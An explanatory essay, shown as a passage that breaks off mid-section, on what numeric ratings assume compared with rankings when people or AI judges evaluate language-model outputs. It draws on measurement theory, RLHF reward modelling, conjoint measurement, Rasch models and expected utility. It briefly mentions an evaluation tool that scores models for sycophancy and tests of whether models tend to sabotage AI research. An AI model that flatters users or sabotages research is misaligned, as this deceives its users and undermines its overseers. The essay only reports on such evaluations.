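# What Numeric Ratings Assume About Human Values That Rankings Do Not

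## What does a rating say that a ranking does not?

Much of what a language model writes can't be checked against an answer key, so those who build and test AI systems ask people or other language models to judge how good it is. A rating scores one piece of output by itself, for example as 4 out of 5. A ranking puts several pieces of output in order from best to worst. The smallest ranking is the pairwise comparison, which records only which of two items is better.

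Suppose someone asks an AI assistant how to treat a minor burn, gets three different answers, and scores them 5, 4 and 1. A second person only ranks the answers, and puts them in the same order. The scores also seem to show that the second answer is nearly as good as the first and that the third is much worse than either. The ranking doesn't show this, because it would be the same if the first person had scored the answers 5, 2 and 1.

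The extra information in a rating, the size of the gap between two scores, may not be real. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, when people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no reason on the face of it to think that the step from 5 to 6 is the same increase in strength of opinion as the step from 6 to 7.

### Where the scores go

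Developers use judgments like these to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. First, labelers read a prompt and two or more answers, and mark which answer they prefer. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer, with higher scores for answers the labelers would probably prefer. Developers usually derive scores from comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts how often one item beats another into a difference between their scores. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

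*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, calls the choice between rankings and ratings the largest decision in collecting human feedback. Common practice is to train on rankings and keep ratings as side information. The two are easy to confuse because labelers often record a comparison on a five-point scale, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". The result is a single integer, so it looks just like a rating. Some early projects used an eight-point scale but kept only which answer won, discarding the strength of the preference. The UltraFeedback dataset started with ratings and derived comparisons from them by pairing the highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one.

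An AI judge is a language model that does the labeler's work. A current example is in Petri, an open-source testing tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025 and later handed over to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. An auditor model plays the user in a conversation with the model under test, and a judge model then reads the transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on 38 built-in dimensions, including sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth), and justifies its scores by citing particular messages. On most dimensions a higher score is worse. Petri comes with over 170 scenarios, so one full run produces more than 6,000 scores. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests of whether models tend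 to sabotage AI research.

The natural way to use 6,000 scores is to average them for each model and compare the averages. Whether that makes sense depends on what kind of scale the scores are on.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The standard vocabulary comes from a dispute in psychology. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to determine whether human sensation could be measured, and its 19 members still disagreed when they delivered their final report in 1940. One member held that a law about the intensity of sensation was meaningless until someone explained what adding two sensations would mean. Stevens (1946), whose loudness scale the committee had chosen as its test case, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that the real disagreement was over the word "measurement". He argued that people assign numbers to things under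 different rules, and that different rules give different kinds of scale.

Types of scale differ in how freely one can change the numbers without losing information. A change that loses no information is called an admissible transformation.

The numbers on an ordinal scale show only order. The usual example is the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which numbers minerals from 1 for the softest to 10 for the hardest. A scratch test shows which of two minerals is harder. Any renumbering that keeps the order is equally correct. For example, *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) replaces 1, 3, 5 and 7 with −5, 5, 289 and 993.

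An interval scale also lets us compare differences, but its zero and unit are arbitrary. For example, we convert temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. The only admissible transformations of an interval scale have this form, changing *x* to *ax* + *b* with *a* greater than zero. These are called positive affine transformations, and they can shift the whole scale or stretch every part of it equally.

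A ratio scale has a real zero as well, so that only the unit is arbitrary. Length is an example. Multiplying by 2.54 turns inches into centimetres, and a plank that is twice as long as another in inches is twice as long in centimetres. Multiplication by a positive number is the only admissible transformation. (Stevens also listed nominal scales, on which numbers serve as mere names, like those on football shirts.)

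### Which statements survive a recoding

If several sets of numbers are equally correct, a conclusion should not depend on which set someone used. Suppes and Zinnes formalize this by defining a statement about measured values as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation.

Temperature provides an example. Suppose yesterday's high was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's is 110. The ratio is 1.10, but in Celsius the same highs are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15. So "today is 1.10 times as hot as yesterday" is not meaningful, because its truth depends on the choice of scale. Ratios of differences don't have this problem. If three days have highs of 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second, and converting to Celsius doesn't change that.

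"Meaningless" is a technical term here. The claim about 1.10 is true or false once someone names the Fahrenheit scale, but its truth depends on that arbitrary convention as well as on the weather.

Comparisons of averages are meaningful on an interval scale because changing the unit and zero point doesn't affect whether they are true. Suppose January's mean temperature is higher than February's. If we recode every reading from *x* to *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, each month's mean *m* becomes *am* + *b*, however many days the month has, so January's mean is still higher. Comparisons of sums may not be meaningful. For example, "The highs of Monday and Tuesday add up to more than Wednesday's" is true for highs of 1, 2 and 2, but becomes false if we subtract one degree from each, because that lowers the sum by two degrees and Wednesday's high by only one. Suppes and Zinnes conclude that whether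 a scale permits addition depends on the whole statement in which the addition occurs.

### Two assistants

Suppose one person rates two answers from each of two assistants on a scale from 1 to 5. Assistant A gets a 2 and a 5, and assistant B gets two 3s, so A has the higher mean, 3.5 to 3. If the scores are recoded so that 2 stays 2, 3 becomes 6 and 5 becomes 8, the answers stay in the same order, but B now has the higher mean, 6 to 5.

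| | Original scores | Mean | Recoded scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 2, 5 | 3.5 | 2, 8 | 5 |
| Assistant B | 3, 3 | 3 | 6, 6 | 6 |

The recoding puts B ahead. If the ratings are only ordinal, both columns of scores are equally correct, and "A is better on average" is not meaningful. If the ratings are on an interval scale, the recoding is invalid because it widens the gap between 2 and 3 but leaves the gap between 3 and 5 unchanged, so A is still ahead.

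What does survive every order-preserving recoding is that A produced both the best answer and the worst one. To get from there to a verdict, one has to weigh A's advantage on the good answer against its disadvantage on the bad one. Write *u*(2), *u*(3) and *u*(5) for how good answers with those scores really are. A is better on average exactly when

*u*(5) − *u*(3) > *u*(3) − *u*(2).

This becomes 2 > 1 with the original scores, which is true, but 2 > 4 with the recoded scores, which is false. The recoding is plausible, because a score of 2 might go to answers with a harmful mistake and 3 to answers that are dull but safe. The step from 2 to 3 could well matter more, then, than all the steps above it combined.

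Suppes and Zinnes stress that the numbers alone do not determine the type of scale; one also has to know which facts about the things measured the numbers are supposed to represent. They compare direct readings of this sort with those of a kitchen scale, which are trustworthy because somebody has checked the spring against known weights. They call instruments whose readings nobody has justified in this way "pseudopointer instruments" and complain that the behavioral sciences use them too often. A form with the digits 1 to 5 at equal distances is a pseudopointer instrument until somebody tests whether the steps between the digits represent equal differences in what is being rated.

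Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal and that, strictly, psychologists should not take means of them. But he granted that the practice often led to fruitful results, and he saw no good in outlawing it. The error, he wrote, depends on how unequal the steps are. Some statisticians reject even this mild version of the rule. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to software that uses the typology as a guide, because it ignores both old criticisms and newer developments in data analysis. That dispute is about whether scale types should dictate which statistics people may compute, and it does not change the arithmetic in the table. An average over many answers may be much harder to overturn than an average over two, but anyone who relies on it still assumes something about the size of the steps.

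### Four assumptions beyond order

When people use a rating as more than an order, they assume that its steps are equal and make at least three other assumptions. Any of the four can hold while the rest fail.

The equal-steps assumption is that going from 2 to 3 is as large an improvement as going from 4 to 5. It matters even when one person gives all the scores in one afternoon.

A rating may also assume a fixed standard for what is good enough. If 3 means "acceptable", an answer rated 2 has failed, whatever the other answers were like. This assumption is separate from the assumption of equal steps. A scale with uneven steps can still have a threshold for passing, and an interval scale doesn't automatically have one, because its zero is arbitrary. Someone has to set the threshold with a description or an example, and the rater has to apply it consistently from one answer to the next.

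Averaging ratings also assumes that a point means the same amount to each rater. Suppose two raters both use evenly spaced steps, but one uses the whole range from 1 to 5 and the other stays between 3 and 4. A one-point difference is routine for the first rater but covers the second's whole range, so their average mostly reflects the first rater's opinions. A difference in severity, where one person scores everything a point lower than the other, is a milder problem because it doesn't change the size of a point and cancels out of a comparison if both people rate every item.

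A developer who treats a rise in the average rating from 3.8 last year to 4.1 this year as progress is assuming that raters still mean the same thing by a 4. The real improvement is larger than 0.3 if raters have become stricter, and there may be none if they have become more lenient.

### What a ranking gives up

Someone who only ranks the answers to a question makes none of these four assumptions. The harsh rater, the rater who stays between 3 and 4, and the rater whose standards have risen since the spring all produce the same order if they prefer the same answers. This is an advantage, but a ranking doesn't show how good the answers are, since A can rank above B when both are excellent or when both are useless.

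On Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, visitors could vote that A is better, that B is better, that the two tie, or that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe these votes with a simple model. In the model, a voter perceives the two answers as having qualities *q*<sub>a</sub> and *q*<sub>b</sub>, and has a threshold *r*, the quality an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter chooses "both are bad" when the better answer falls below *r*. Otherwise the vote depends on which answer is better. A pure ranking keeps the comparison of *q*<sub>a</sub> with *q*<sub>b</sub> and discards *r*.

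Recording only rankings loses a sizable amount of information. Chen and colleagues found that 17.1% of about 1.26 million votes between models that did not change over the period were for "both are bad". A site without that button would have had to record those votes as wins or ties. But voters became harsher in their use of the button over time, while their preferences between stronger and weaker models held steady, so the information a ranking discards here was also the less stable part of the data.

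A ranking shows which answer is best, but not whether that answer is good enough to use. This may be tolerable in training. The preferred answer in a comparison is often just the least bad one, and Lambert notes that models can still learn from a comparison in which every answer is wrong. The gap is more serious for a decision about whether to release a model. Separate rankings also don't show how their answers compare with each other. If one ranks three answers about burns and another ranks three about tax law, the best answer about burns may still be better or worse than the worst one about tax law.

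A ranking also provides no way to weigh one large change against several small ones. If an update to an assistant makes nine answers slightly better and one much worse, counting comparisons gives nine wins to one, whether the worse answer contains a clumsy sentence or recommends a fatal dose. Ratings can be added. If nine answers rise from 3 to 4 and one falls from 5 to 1, the total rises by five points and the update looks worthwhile. But that conclusion is right only if the fall from 5 to 1 does less than nine times as much harm as a single rise from 3 to 4 does good.

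## What must be true for the steps on a rating scale to be equal?

Whether a fall from 5 to 1 outweighs nine rises from 3 to 4 depends on the sizes of the steps, and the digits on the form don't show those sizes. In the representational theory of measurement, which psychologists and philosophers developed from about 1950, the evidence must come from observations, which need not include numbers. A researcher observes a relation among the things to be measured, such as which of two rods is longer, and then proves that it has the same structure as a relation among numbers.

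In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes divide measurement into two problems. A representation theorem shows that if the observations satisfy certain conditions, called axioms, some assignment of numbers represents them. A uniqueness theorem shows which other assignments would represent them equally well, and so determines the type of scale.

Suppose a rater can compare any two answers, and whenever the rater judges *a* at least as good as *b* and *b* at least as good as *c*, the rater also judges *a* at least as good as *c*. If the set of answers is finite, we can then assign them numbers that preserve the rater's order. But this scale is only ordinal, so justifying equal steps requires more from the rater than these comparisons.

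### Comparing differences

One option is to have people compare gaps. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, start from judgments that the gap in preference between *x* and *y* is no greater than the gap between *z* and *w*. Four of their eleven axioms require that the person can compare any two items and any two gaps, and that both kinds of comparison are transitive. Three set basic properties of gaps: a gap has the same size in both directions, equally good items are interchangeable, and if *y* lies between *x* and *z*, the gap from *x* to *y* is smaller than the gap from *x* to *z*. Another requires gaps to add up: if each of two adjacent gaps is no larger than its counterpart in another adjacent pair, their total is no larger either. The last three guarantee enough items to measure with, by requiring that every pair has a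 midpoint, that a smaller gap always fits inside a larger one, and that enough copies of a small gap will cover any large one.

If all eleven hold, there is a function φ that gives each item a number, such that

|φ(*x*) − φ(*y*)| ≤ |φ(*z*) − φ(*w*)|

exactly when the person judges the first gap to be no greater than the second. Any two functions that do this differ only by a positive affine transformation, so φ is an interval scale.

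Suppes and Winet thought that researchers in some fields could ask people to compare differences in preference directly, but they also looked for choices that would reveal which difference is larger. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) identify this link between preference differences and choices as the original part of Suppes's approach. In one proposed experiment, a housewife receives a toaster and a waxer, and may trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she trades the toaster, the experimenter infers that replacing it is at least as large an improvement for her as replacing the waxer. But she is also choosing between two pairs of appliances, so the inference is sound only if the value of each appliance to her doesn't depend on which other one she has.

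The same method works for AI answers. Suppose a rater has scored four answers about treating minor burns. One recommends butter (score 1), one recommends ice (2), one recommends cool running water (4), and a full answer recommends the water and also explains how to cover the burn and when to see a doctor (5). One user is about to receive the butter answer and another the water answer. The rater can improve only one of them, either from butter to ice or from water to the full answer. Both improvements add one point, but the rater clearly prefers to improve the water answer, so the steps between the scores are unequal. This preference doesn't violate the axioms, because an interval scale with different numbers might still fit.

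Now suppose the two users are about to receive the butter answer and the ice answer, and the rater can change butter to water or ice to the full answer. The rater changes butter to water to get rid of the worst advice. This does violate the axioms. If the gap from butter to ice is smaller than the gap from water to the full answer, it must stay smaller when the gap from ice to water is added to both. In both cases, the users end up with either ice and water or butter and the full answer, but the rater chose a different outcome each time, so no numbers fit both choices.

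Another kind of violation can occur with only three items. A rater may see no difference in quality between the first and second answers, or between the second and third, yet find the third better than the first. Suppes and Zinnes describe the same pattern in the loudness of tones, where differences too small to hear add up to one that people can hear.

Even a rater who passes every test may use the scores unevenly. Suppose the rater's gap judgments give values of 0, 1, 5, 6 and 7 to answers scored 1 to 5. The scores aren't on an interval scale even though the values are, because the step from 2 to 3 is four times as large as any other. Equal steps therefore require both that the rater's judgments of quality have the right structure and that the scores rise linearly with the values.

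Suppes and Zinnes describe a check that can be used on a five-point form. If the answer scored 2 is halfway between those scored 1 and 3, the 3 is halfway between the 2 and the 4, and the 4 is halfway between the 3 and the 5, then the 3 must also be halfway between the 1 and the 5. They complain that psychologists who asked people to find the midpoints between sensations did not make this check often enough.

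The axiom about midpoints requires infinitely many items, since each midpoint creates two new gaps to divide. For practical use, Suppes and Zinnes offer a finite version with a standard set of equally spaced items, like a chemist's set of weights. A researcher can then place any other item between two members of the set. But finite data also make the axioms harder to test. Rizza (2025) points out in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry* that, in experiments that combine several factors, a set of judgments may pass the tests of individual axioms even though no numbers fit all the judgments. The researcher has to write the judgments as inequalities and check whether the inequalities have a solution.

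### Getting differences from order alone

The physicist Norman Campbell argued that measurement depends on an operation for joining things, such as laying rods end to end, and that psychology had none. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed how to measure without such an operation, using a method they called conjoint measurement. If two factors affect an overall judgment, researchers can use the order of the combinations to infer the size of the steps in each factor.

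Suppose a rater ranks nine answers from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). The answers cover every combination of three levels of accuracy and three tones.

| | Curt | Neutral | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Partly right | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Right | 5 | 8 | 9 |

If two answers have the same tone, the more accurate one ranks higher, whatever that tone is, and if two answers are equally accurate, the warmer one ranks higher, however accurate they are. This condition is called independence or single cancellation. Without it, adding separate values for accuracy and tone cannot reproduce the ranking.

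The ranking also implies comparisons between steps. The partly right, curt answer ranks above the wrong, neutral one, so going from wrong to partly right is worth more than going from curt to neutral. The partly right, neutral answer ranks above the right, curt one, so going from curt to neutral is worth more than going from partly right to right. The first step in accuracy is therefore larger than the second, although the rater never compared two steps.

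The table also has to satisfy double cancellation. The right, neutral answer scores higher than the partly right, warm one, so going from partly right to right is worth more than going from neutral to warm. The first step in accuracy is also worth more than the first step in tone, so the whole range of accuracy must be worth more than the whole range of tone. The right, curt answer therefore has to score higher than the wrong, warm one, and it does, by 5 to 4.

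Adding values of 0, 5 and 8 for accuracy to values of 0, 4 and 6 for tone reproduces the whole ranking. The sums are 0, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12 and 14, so ranks 1 and 2 are four units apart, while ranks 2 and 3 are one unit apart.

In the next table, the rater has changed one judgment and now prefers the wrong, warm answer to the right, curt one.

| | Curt | Neutral | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1 | 2 | 5 |
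| Partly right | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Right | 4 | 8 | 9 |

Independence still holds, since the ranks rise along every row and column, but double cancellation fails. Each step in accuracy is worth more than the corresponding step in tone, yet the two accuracy steps together are worth less than the two tone steps. As a result, no values assigned to accuracy and tone can be added to reproduce this ranking.

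A table with nine cells doesn't determine the numbers exactly. In the first table, accuracy values of 0, 10 and 16 with tone values of 0, 9 and 13 also work. Luce and Tukey added axioms that require finely graded factors and rule out infinitely large steps. They proved that, with these axioms, both factors and the overall judgment are on interval scales. With three or more factors, such as accuracy, tone and length, double cancellation doesn't have to be assumed separately if independence is suitably strengthened.

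There are reasons to doubt that judgments of AI answers meet these conditions, though this is an empirical question. A warm tone may improve a correct answer but make a wrong one worse by making the mistake more persuasive, which would violate independence. Two steps are equal in this sense when a rater would trade either for the same change in the other factor. Luce and Suppes note that a multiplicative representation, in which equal trade-offs appear as equal ratios, fits the same ranking. The ranking therefore doesn't determine which representation to use.

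### Category ratings and magnitude estimates

Psychologists have studied equal steps most closely in judgments of sensation, where they can control the stimulus. In a category rating, a person sorts tones into numbered categories, such as 1 to 7 for loudness. In magnitude estimation, the person chooses numbers in proportion to the sensation, so a tone that seems twice as loud gets a number twice as large. If equal steps between numbers matched equal steps in loudness for both methods, plotting one set of results against the other would give a straight line.

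Stevens and another psychologist, Eugene Galanter, compared the methods in *Ratio scales and category scales for a dozen perceptual continua* (1957). For sensations that vary in amount, such as loudness, category ratings plotted against magnitude estimates formed a curve. Stevens reports in *On the psychophysical law* (1957) that the ratings rose more and more slowly as the estimates increased. In an invented example, three tones with magnitude estimates of 10, 20 and 40 might get category ratings of 2, 4 and 6. The middle tone is halfway between the others by the ratings but only a third of the way up from the quietest by the estimates, so at least one method must have unequal steps in loudness.

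Stevens trusted the magnitude estimates and later argued that category ratings were biased because people cannot compute differences between sensations. Birnbaum (1980) tested a different explanation, that people compare stimuli in the same way whether they are told to judge ratios or differences. Data from nine experiments strongly favored this explanation. On this view, the instructions change how people turn a comparison into a number, so a person saying "twice" doesn't show that the sensation has doubled.

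Magnitude estimation needs justification too. Luce and Suppes report that the psychologist Joel Michell thought Stevens's case for it was little more than a play on the word "ratio", which appeared in both the instructions and the name of the scale. Narens (2006) notes that the method makes assumptions about the things being measured, and that the numbers people give could conflict with them. In the 1990s he turned some of these assumptions into axioms, and later experiments supported the most important one, a form of commutativity. Under this axiom, doubling how loud a tone seems and then tripling it should give the same result as tripling it and then doubling it.

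A 1-to-10 score for an AI answer is a category rating. There is no reason to expect its steps to be more even than those of a loudness rating, and developers have nothing like sound pressure that they can control.

### Thresholds on a hidden scale

Statisticians often handle uneven steps by treating a rating as a coarse reading of a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that can take any value. In the model called ordered probit, an answer has a quality μ, and on each occasion the rater perceives that quality plus some random noise. The scale has cut points, or thresholds, and the score depends on which two the perceived quality falls between. If the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the probability of a score of *k* or lower is

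*P*(score ≤ *k*) = Φ((τ<sub>*k*</sub> − μ)/σ),

where τ<sub>*k*</sub> is the threshold between *k* and *k* + 1, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Researchers estimate the thresholds from the data, so the digits need not be equally spaced. If the four thresholds on a five-point scale are at 0, 0.5, 2 and 2.5, a score of 3 covers three times as much of the hidden scale as a score of 2 or 4. Estimating the thresholds improves on averaging the digits, but it raises the question of what makes the hidden scale an interval scale.

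The sizes of the gaps on the hidden scale depend on what we assume about the noise. Suppose we replace every perceived quality and every threshold with its exponential. Every perception still falls between the same two thresholds, so the predicted scores are the same. But the gaps have changed, and the noise, which was equally wide for all answers, is now wider for better ones. Both versions fit the ratings equally well, so the modeler chooses between them by assuming that the noise is normal and equally wide everywhere.

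A good fit is evidence for a scale on which raters are equally inconsistent everywhere, because a single set of thresholds with equal noise can't reproduce every possible pattern of scores. But it doesn't show that steps that are equally hard to tell apart are equally valuable. Gustav Fechner made a similar assumption in 1860, when he measured sensation by counting just noticeable differences as equal units. Luce and Suppes object that he gave no empirical reason to treat them as equal.

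The noise may not be a stable unit either. Luce and Suppes report that in experiments where people identify which of several stimuli they were given, the estimated spread of the noise is about three times as large with seven possible stimuli as with two. The size of a unit on the hidden scale then depends on what else the person might have been shown.

The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for analyzing tests, has a closer connection to conjoint measurement. It gives the probability that a person with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty β:

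*P* = exp(θ − β) / (1 + exp(θ − β)).

In the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal θ − β, the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. For ratings, θ could be the quality of an AI answer and β the standard that a particular rater requires for a 4 or higher. An answer of quality 0 then has a 0.73 probability of getting at least a 4 from a rater whose standard is −1, and so does an answer of quality 1 from a rater whose standard is 0. Because the probability depends only on the difference between θ and β, a table of probabilities from the model always satisfies single and double cancellation.

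In *The Complementarity of Psychometrics and the Representational Theory of Measurement*, Vessonen argues that a good fit to the Rasch model is evidence for an interval scale, because data that match the model's predictions also show the patterns that Luce and Tukey's cancellation axioms require. She doesn't regard it as proof, because a test of fit checks several assumptions at once and can miss violations. Researchers also can't directly test the axioms about finely graded factors and infinitely large steps.

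Vessonen's argument is convincing for data that could have failed the test. A researcher who fits only the average score of each answer has no table of answers and standards in which cancellation could fail. Adding parameters can also weaken the evidence. Some extensions of the Rasch model let questions differ in how sharply they separate able from less able people. The curves for two questions can then cross, so the first question is harder than the second for some people and easier for others, which violates independence. Such a model may fit better because the data lack the structure that would justify an interval scale.

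### The dispute over permissible statistics

In 1953, the statistician Frederic Lord published an early challenge to Stevens's rule against taking means of ordinal data. In his parable, a freshman football team complains that the shirt numbers it got from a vending machine are too low. A statistician averages the numbers and shows that the team is unlikely to have received such a low set by chance. When someone objects that football numbers are only names, he replies that the arithmetic works the same way whatever the numbers stand for.

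Lord was right that the calculation answers the freshmen's complaint about how the machine handed out numbers, but it would not show that the freshmen are worse players. Similarly, the mean of an AI system's scores can help predict its scores next month, whatever the digits measure, but that doesn't make it a measure of quality.

Velleman and Wilkinson, who opposed using scale types to choose statistics, give an example in which the scale type depends on the question. Guests at a reception received raffle tickets numbered in order of arrival. When the winning number, 126, was announced, one guest checked whether it matched hers, then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room. She used the number first as a name and then as a count. This is a good argument against permanently assigning a scale type to a column of data, but each use still has to be justified. The guest could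 treat the number as a count only because the tickets started at 1 and no numbers were skipped.

Michell's criticism concerns more than the choice of statistics. The textbook chapter *Measurement Theory* includes him among those who hold that standard practice in psychology may not show that mental attributes are quantities at all. An attribute might have an order without having differences of any definite size, and then there would be no equal steps to measure, however good the questionnaire. Applied to AI, the criticism is that developers assume "helpfulness" is a quantity because the rating form uses numbers.

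Vessonen agrees that psychologists often assume without testing that a scale is interval, but she thinks they already have some of the tools to test this. Measurement theorists work out which conditions would justify the numbers, and statistical models such as Rasch's can help show whether those conditions hold. She also accepts that a test without such support can predict well, though there is less reason to call it a measurement.

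Rizza argues that measurement theory shows what follows from particular assumptions, and that researchers may choose different ones. He is replying to those who see the theory as a set of prohibitions. He still warns that averages of purely ordinal data are easy to manipulate.

Researchers can also know more than the order of the ratings without knowing the size of every gap. Rizza discusses the philosopher Cristian Philippi's proposal to allow recodings that keep the order and never make higher steps larger relative to lower ones, and he points out that measurement theory can accommodate such scales. Suppose assistant A's two answers score 2 and 5, and assistant B's score 3 and 4. If the step from 2 to 3 is worth at least as much as the step from 4 to 5, B is at least as good on average. The order alone doesn't support that conclusion, and assuming equal steps would produce a tie.

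## Can gambles, time or money measure how much someone values an outcome?

Another way to measure how much better one outcome is than another is to ask what people would give up to get the better one. They can accept a risk of something worse, give up years of life, or pay money. The risk-based approach has the most developed theory, which goes back to a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947.

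### An interval scale from a ranking of gambles

The theorem is about a person who compares lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In the theorem's modern form, the person's preferences must satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries *P* and *Q*, the person finds *P* at least as good as *Q*, or *Q* at least as good as *P*, or both.
- Transitivity: if the person finds *P* at least as good as *Q*, and *Q* at least as good as *R*, then the person finds *P* at least as good as *R*.
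- Continuity: if the person prefers *P* to *Q* and *Q* to *R*, there is a probability *p* at which a chance *p* of *P*, and otherwise *R*, is exactly as good as *Q*.
- Independence: *P* is at least as good as *Q* exactly when a chance *p* of *P*, and otherwise *R*, is at least as good as the same chance of *Q*, and otherwise *R*. This holds for any *R* and any *p* above zero.

If all four hold, there is a function *u* that gives each outcome a number, its utility, such that the person finds *P* at least as good as *Q* exactly when *P*'s expected utility is at least as high as *Q*'s. We calculate a lottery's expected utility by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. Any other function that reproduces the person's preferences in this way is a positive affine transformation of *u*, so *u* is an interval scale.

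We assign the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Continuity implies that every other outcome is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best outcome with some probability and the worst otherwise. That probability is the outcome's utility. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble without making the lottery better or worse. Every lottery then reduces to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the person prefers the lottery with the higher overall chance of the best.

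The person only ranks lotteries, without stating a number for any outcome or comparing the gaps in value between outcomes. Luce and Tukey's conjoint measurement also uses only an order as input, though not an order of lotteries. Ranking the outcomes alone would give only an ordinal scale.

The standard gamble applies this to one outcome at a time. Suppose an assistant might give a user a full answer about treating a burn, a vague but harmless answer, or a dangerous one. A rater can let the user have the vague answer for certain, or choose a gamble that gives the full answer with probability *p* and otherwise the dangerous one. The experimenter varies *p* until the rater has no preference. If this happens at 70%, then

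*u*(vague) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

On a form that runs from 0 to 10, the same rater might have scored the three answers 0, 5 and 10, with equal steps. With the utilities from the gamble, the step from dangerous to vague is more than twice as large as the step from vague to full. Squaring those utilities would keep the answers in order but lower the vague answer's utility from 0.7 to 0.49. The gamble's expected utility would still be 0.7, so the gamble would rank above the vague answer, even though the rater said the two were equally good.

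Gambles could also show whether nine rises from 3 to 4 make up for one fall from 5 to 1. Suppose an answer scored 1 has a utility of 0 and an answer scored 5 has a utility of 1. If the rater's choices between gambles imply utilities of 0.90 for a 3 and 0.95 for a 4, the nine rises add a total of 0.45 and the fall subtracts 1. This rater would keep the old assistant for a user who is equally likely to ask any of the ten questions.

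### Strength of preference or attitude to risk?

The theorem puzzled economists when it appeared. Since the early twentieth century, most had come to think that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences, and that economics needed nothing more. According to Baccelli and Mongin, some now thought von Neumann and Morgenstern had restored the older idea of utility as a quantity of satisfaction, while others thought the new utility was still ordinal. The economist William Baumol wrote in 1958 of "the cardinal utility which is ordinal".

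The case for reading utility as strength of preference uses lotteries with even chances. Suppose someone prefers a 50–50 chance of *w* or *z* to a 50–50 chance of *x* or *y*. Then

½*u*(*w*) + ½*u*(*z*) > ½*u*(*x*) + ½*u*(*y*),

and rearranging gives

*u*(*w*) − *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*).

Luce and the mathematician Howard Raiffa argued in 1957 that subtracting utilities cannot show that this person's preference for *w* over *x* is stronger than the preference for *y* over *z*, because none of the axioms concerns strength of preference. Daniel Ellsberg had argued in 1954 that the old and the new "measurable utility" were different concepts. Baccelli and Mongin agree with the critics. They argue that differences in utility describe how a person responds to risk, and that any further meaning requires further axioms. Of the methods that Suppes proposed for revealing preference differences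 through choices, they accept only the ones without risk, such as the swaps of household appliances.

Suppose, for example, that two raters both say the vague answer is as good as a 70% chance of the full answer and a 30% chance of the dangerous one. The first rater is neutral about risk and places the vague answer 70% of the way up from dangerous to full. The second places it only 49% of the way up, but he dislikes risk, and his utility for an answer is the square root of the value he sees in it, so the vague answer's utility is also 0.7. Both raters rank every lottery over these three answers in the same order, so no choice between such lotteries can tell them apart. The decision analysts James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin later built this distinction into their theory, using one function for strength of preference and a second to convert it into utility. The curve of the second function represents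 the person's attitude to risk.

The uniqueness result also holds only if we represent the person as ranking lotteries by the ordinary average of their utilities. We could instead replace each utility with its exponential and rank lotteries by a geometric average, raising each number to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. The lotteries would stay in the same order, but utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1 would become 1, 2.01 and 2.72, so the first step would be 1.4 times as large as the second instead of 2.3 times. Baccelli and Mongin call a scale that depends on this choice "relatively cardinal". They don't think the dependence disqualifies it, since scales built from direct comparisons of differences also depend on a choice of format.

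This matters when someone says that, leaving risk aside, one improvement is larger than another. It doesn't affect someone who only has to choose between gambles, such as a developer choosing between two versions of an assistant that each produce good and bad answers with certain probabilities.

Whether the two kinds of scale agree in practice is an empirical question. A thought experiment by the economist Matthew Rabin shows that people's caution can't always come from the value they see in the outcomes. As Wakker (2017) describes it, an expected-utility maximizer who would turn down a 50–50 gamble of losing $10 or gaining $11 at any level of wealth must also turn down any 50–50 gamble that might lose $100, however large the possible gain. Nobody values money in a way that would make that sensible, so small gambles must also measure something besides how much people value the outcomes.

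In *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007) measured the utility of money twice, once from risky choices and once from people's judgments of how strongly they preferred one amount to another. They analyzed the risky choices with prospect theory, a model of how people choose that allows for known departures from expected utility. The resulting scale agreed well with the judgments of strength. This is the best evidence here that gambles can recover strength of preference, though it required correcting for those departures. Money is also an easy case because, unlike answers from an AI system, it comes in amounts that people can subtract.

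### The same illnesses, measured four ways

To calculate quality-adjusted life years, health economists need to know how much better one state of health is than another. Ten years in a state with a weight of 0.7 count as seven years in full health, so the measured benefit of a treatment depends on how far apart the weights are. Besides the standard gamble, researchers commonly use two other methods to get weights. In a time trade-off, a person says how many years in full health would be as good as, for example, ten years in the impaired state. If the answer is seven, the weight is 0.7. On a visual analogue scale, the person marks a point on a line between the best and the worst health.

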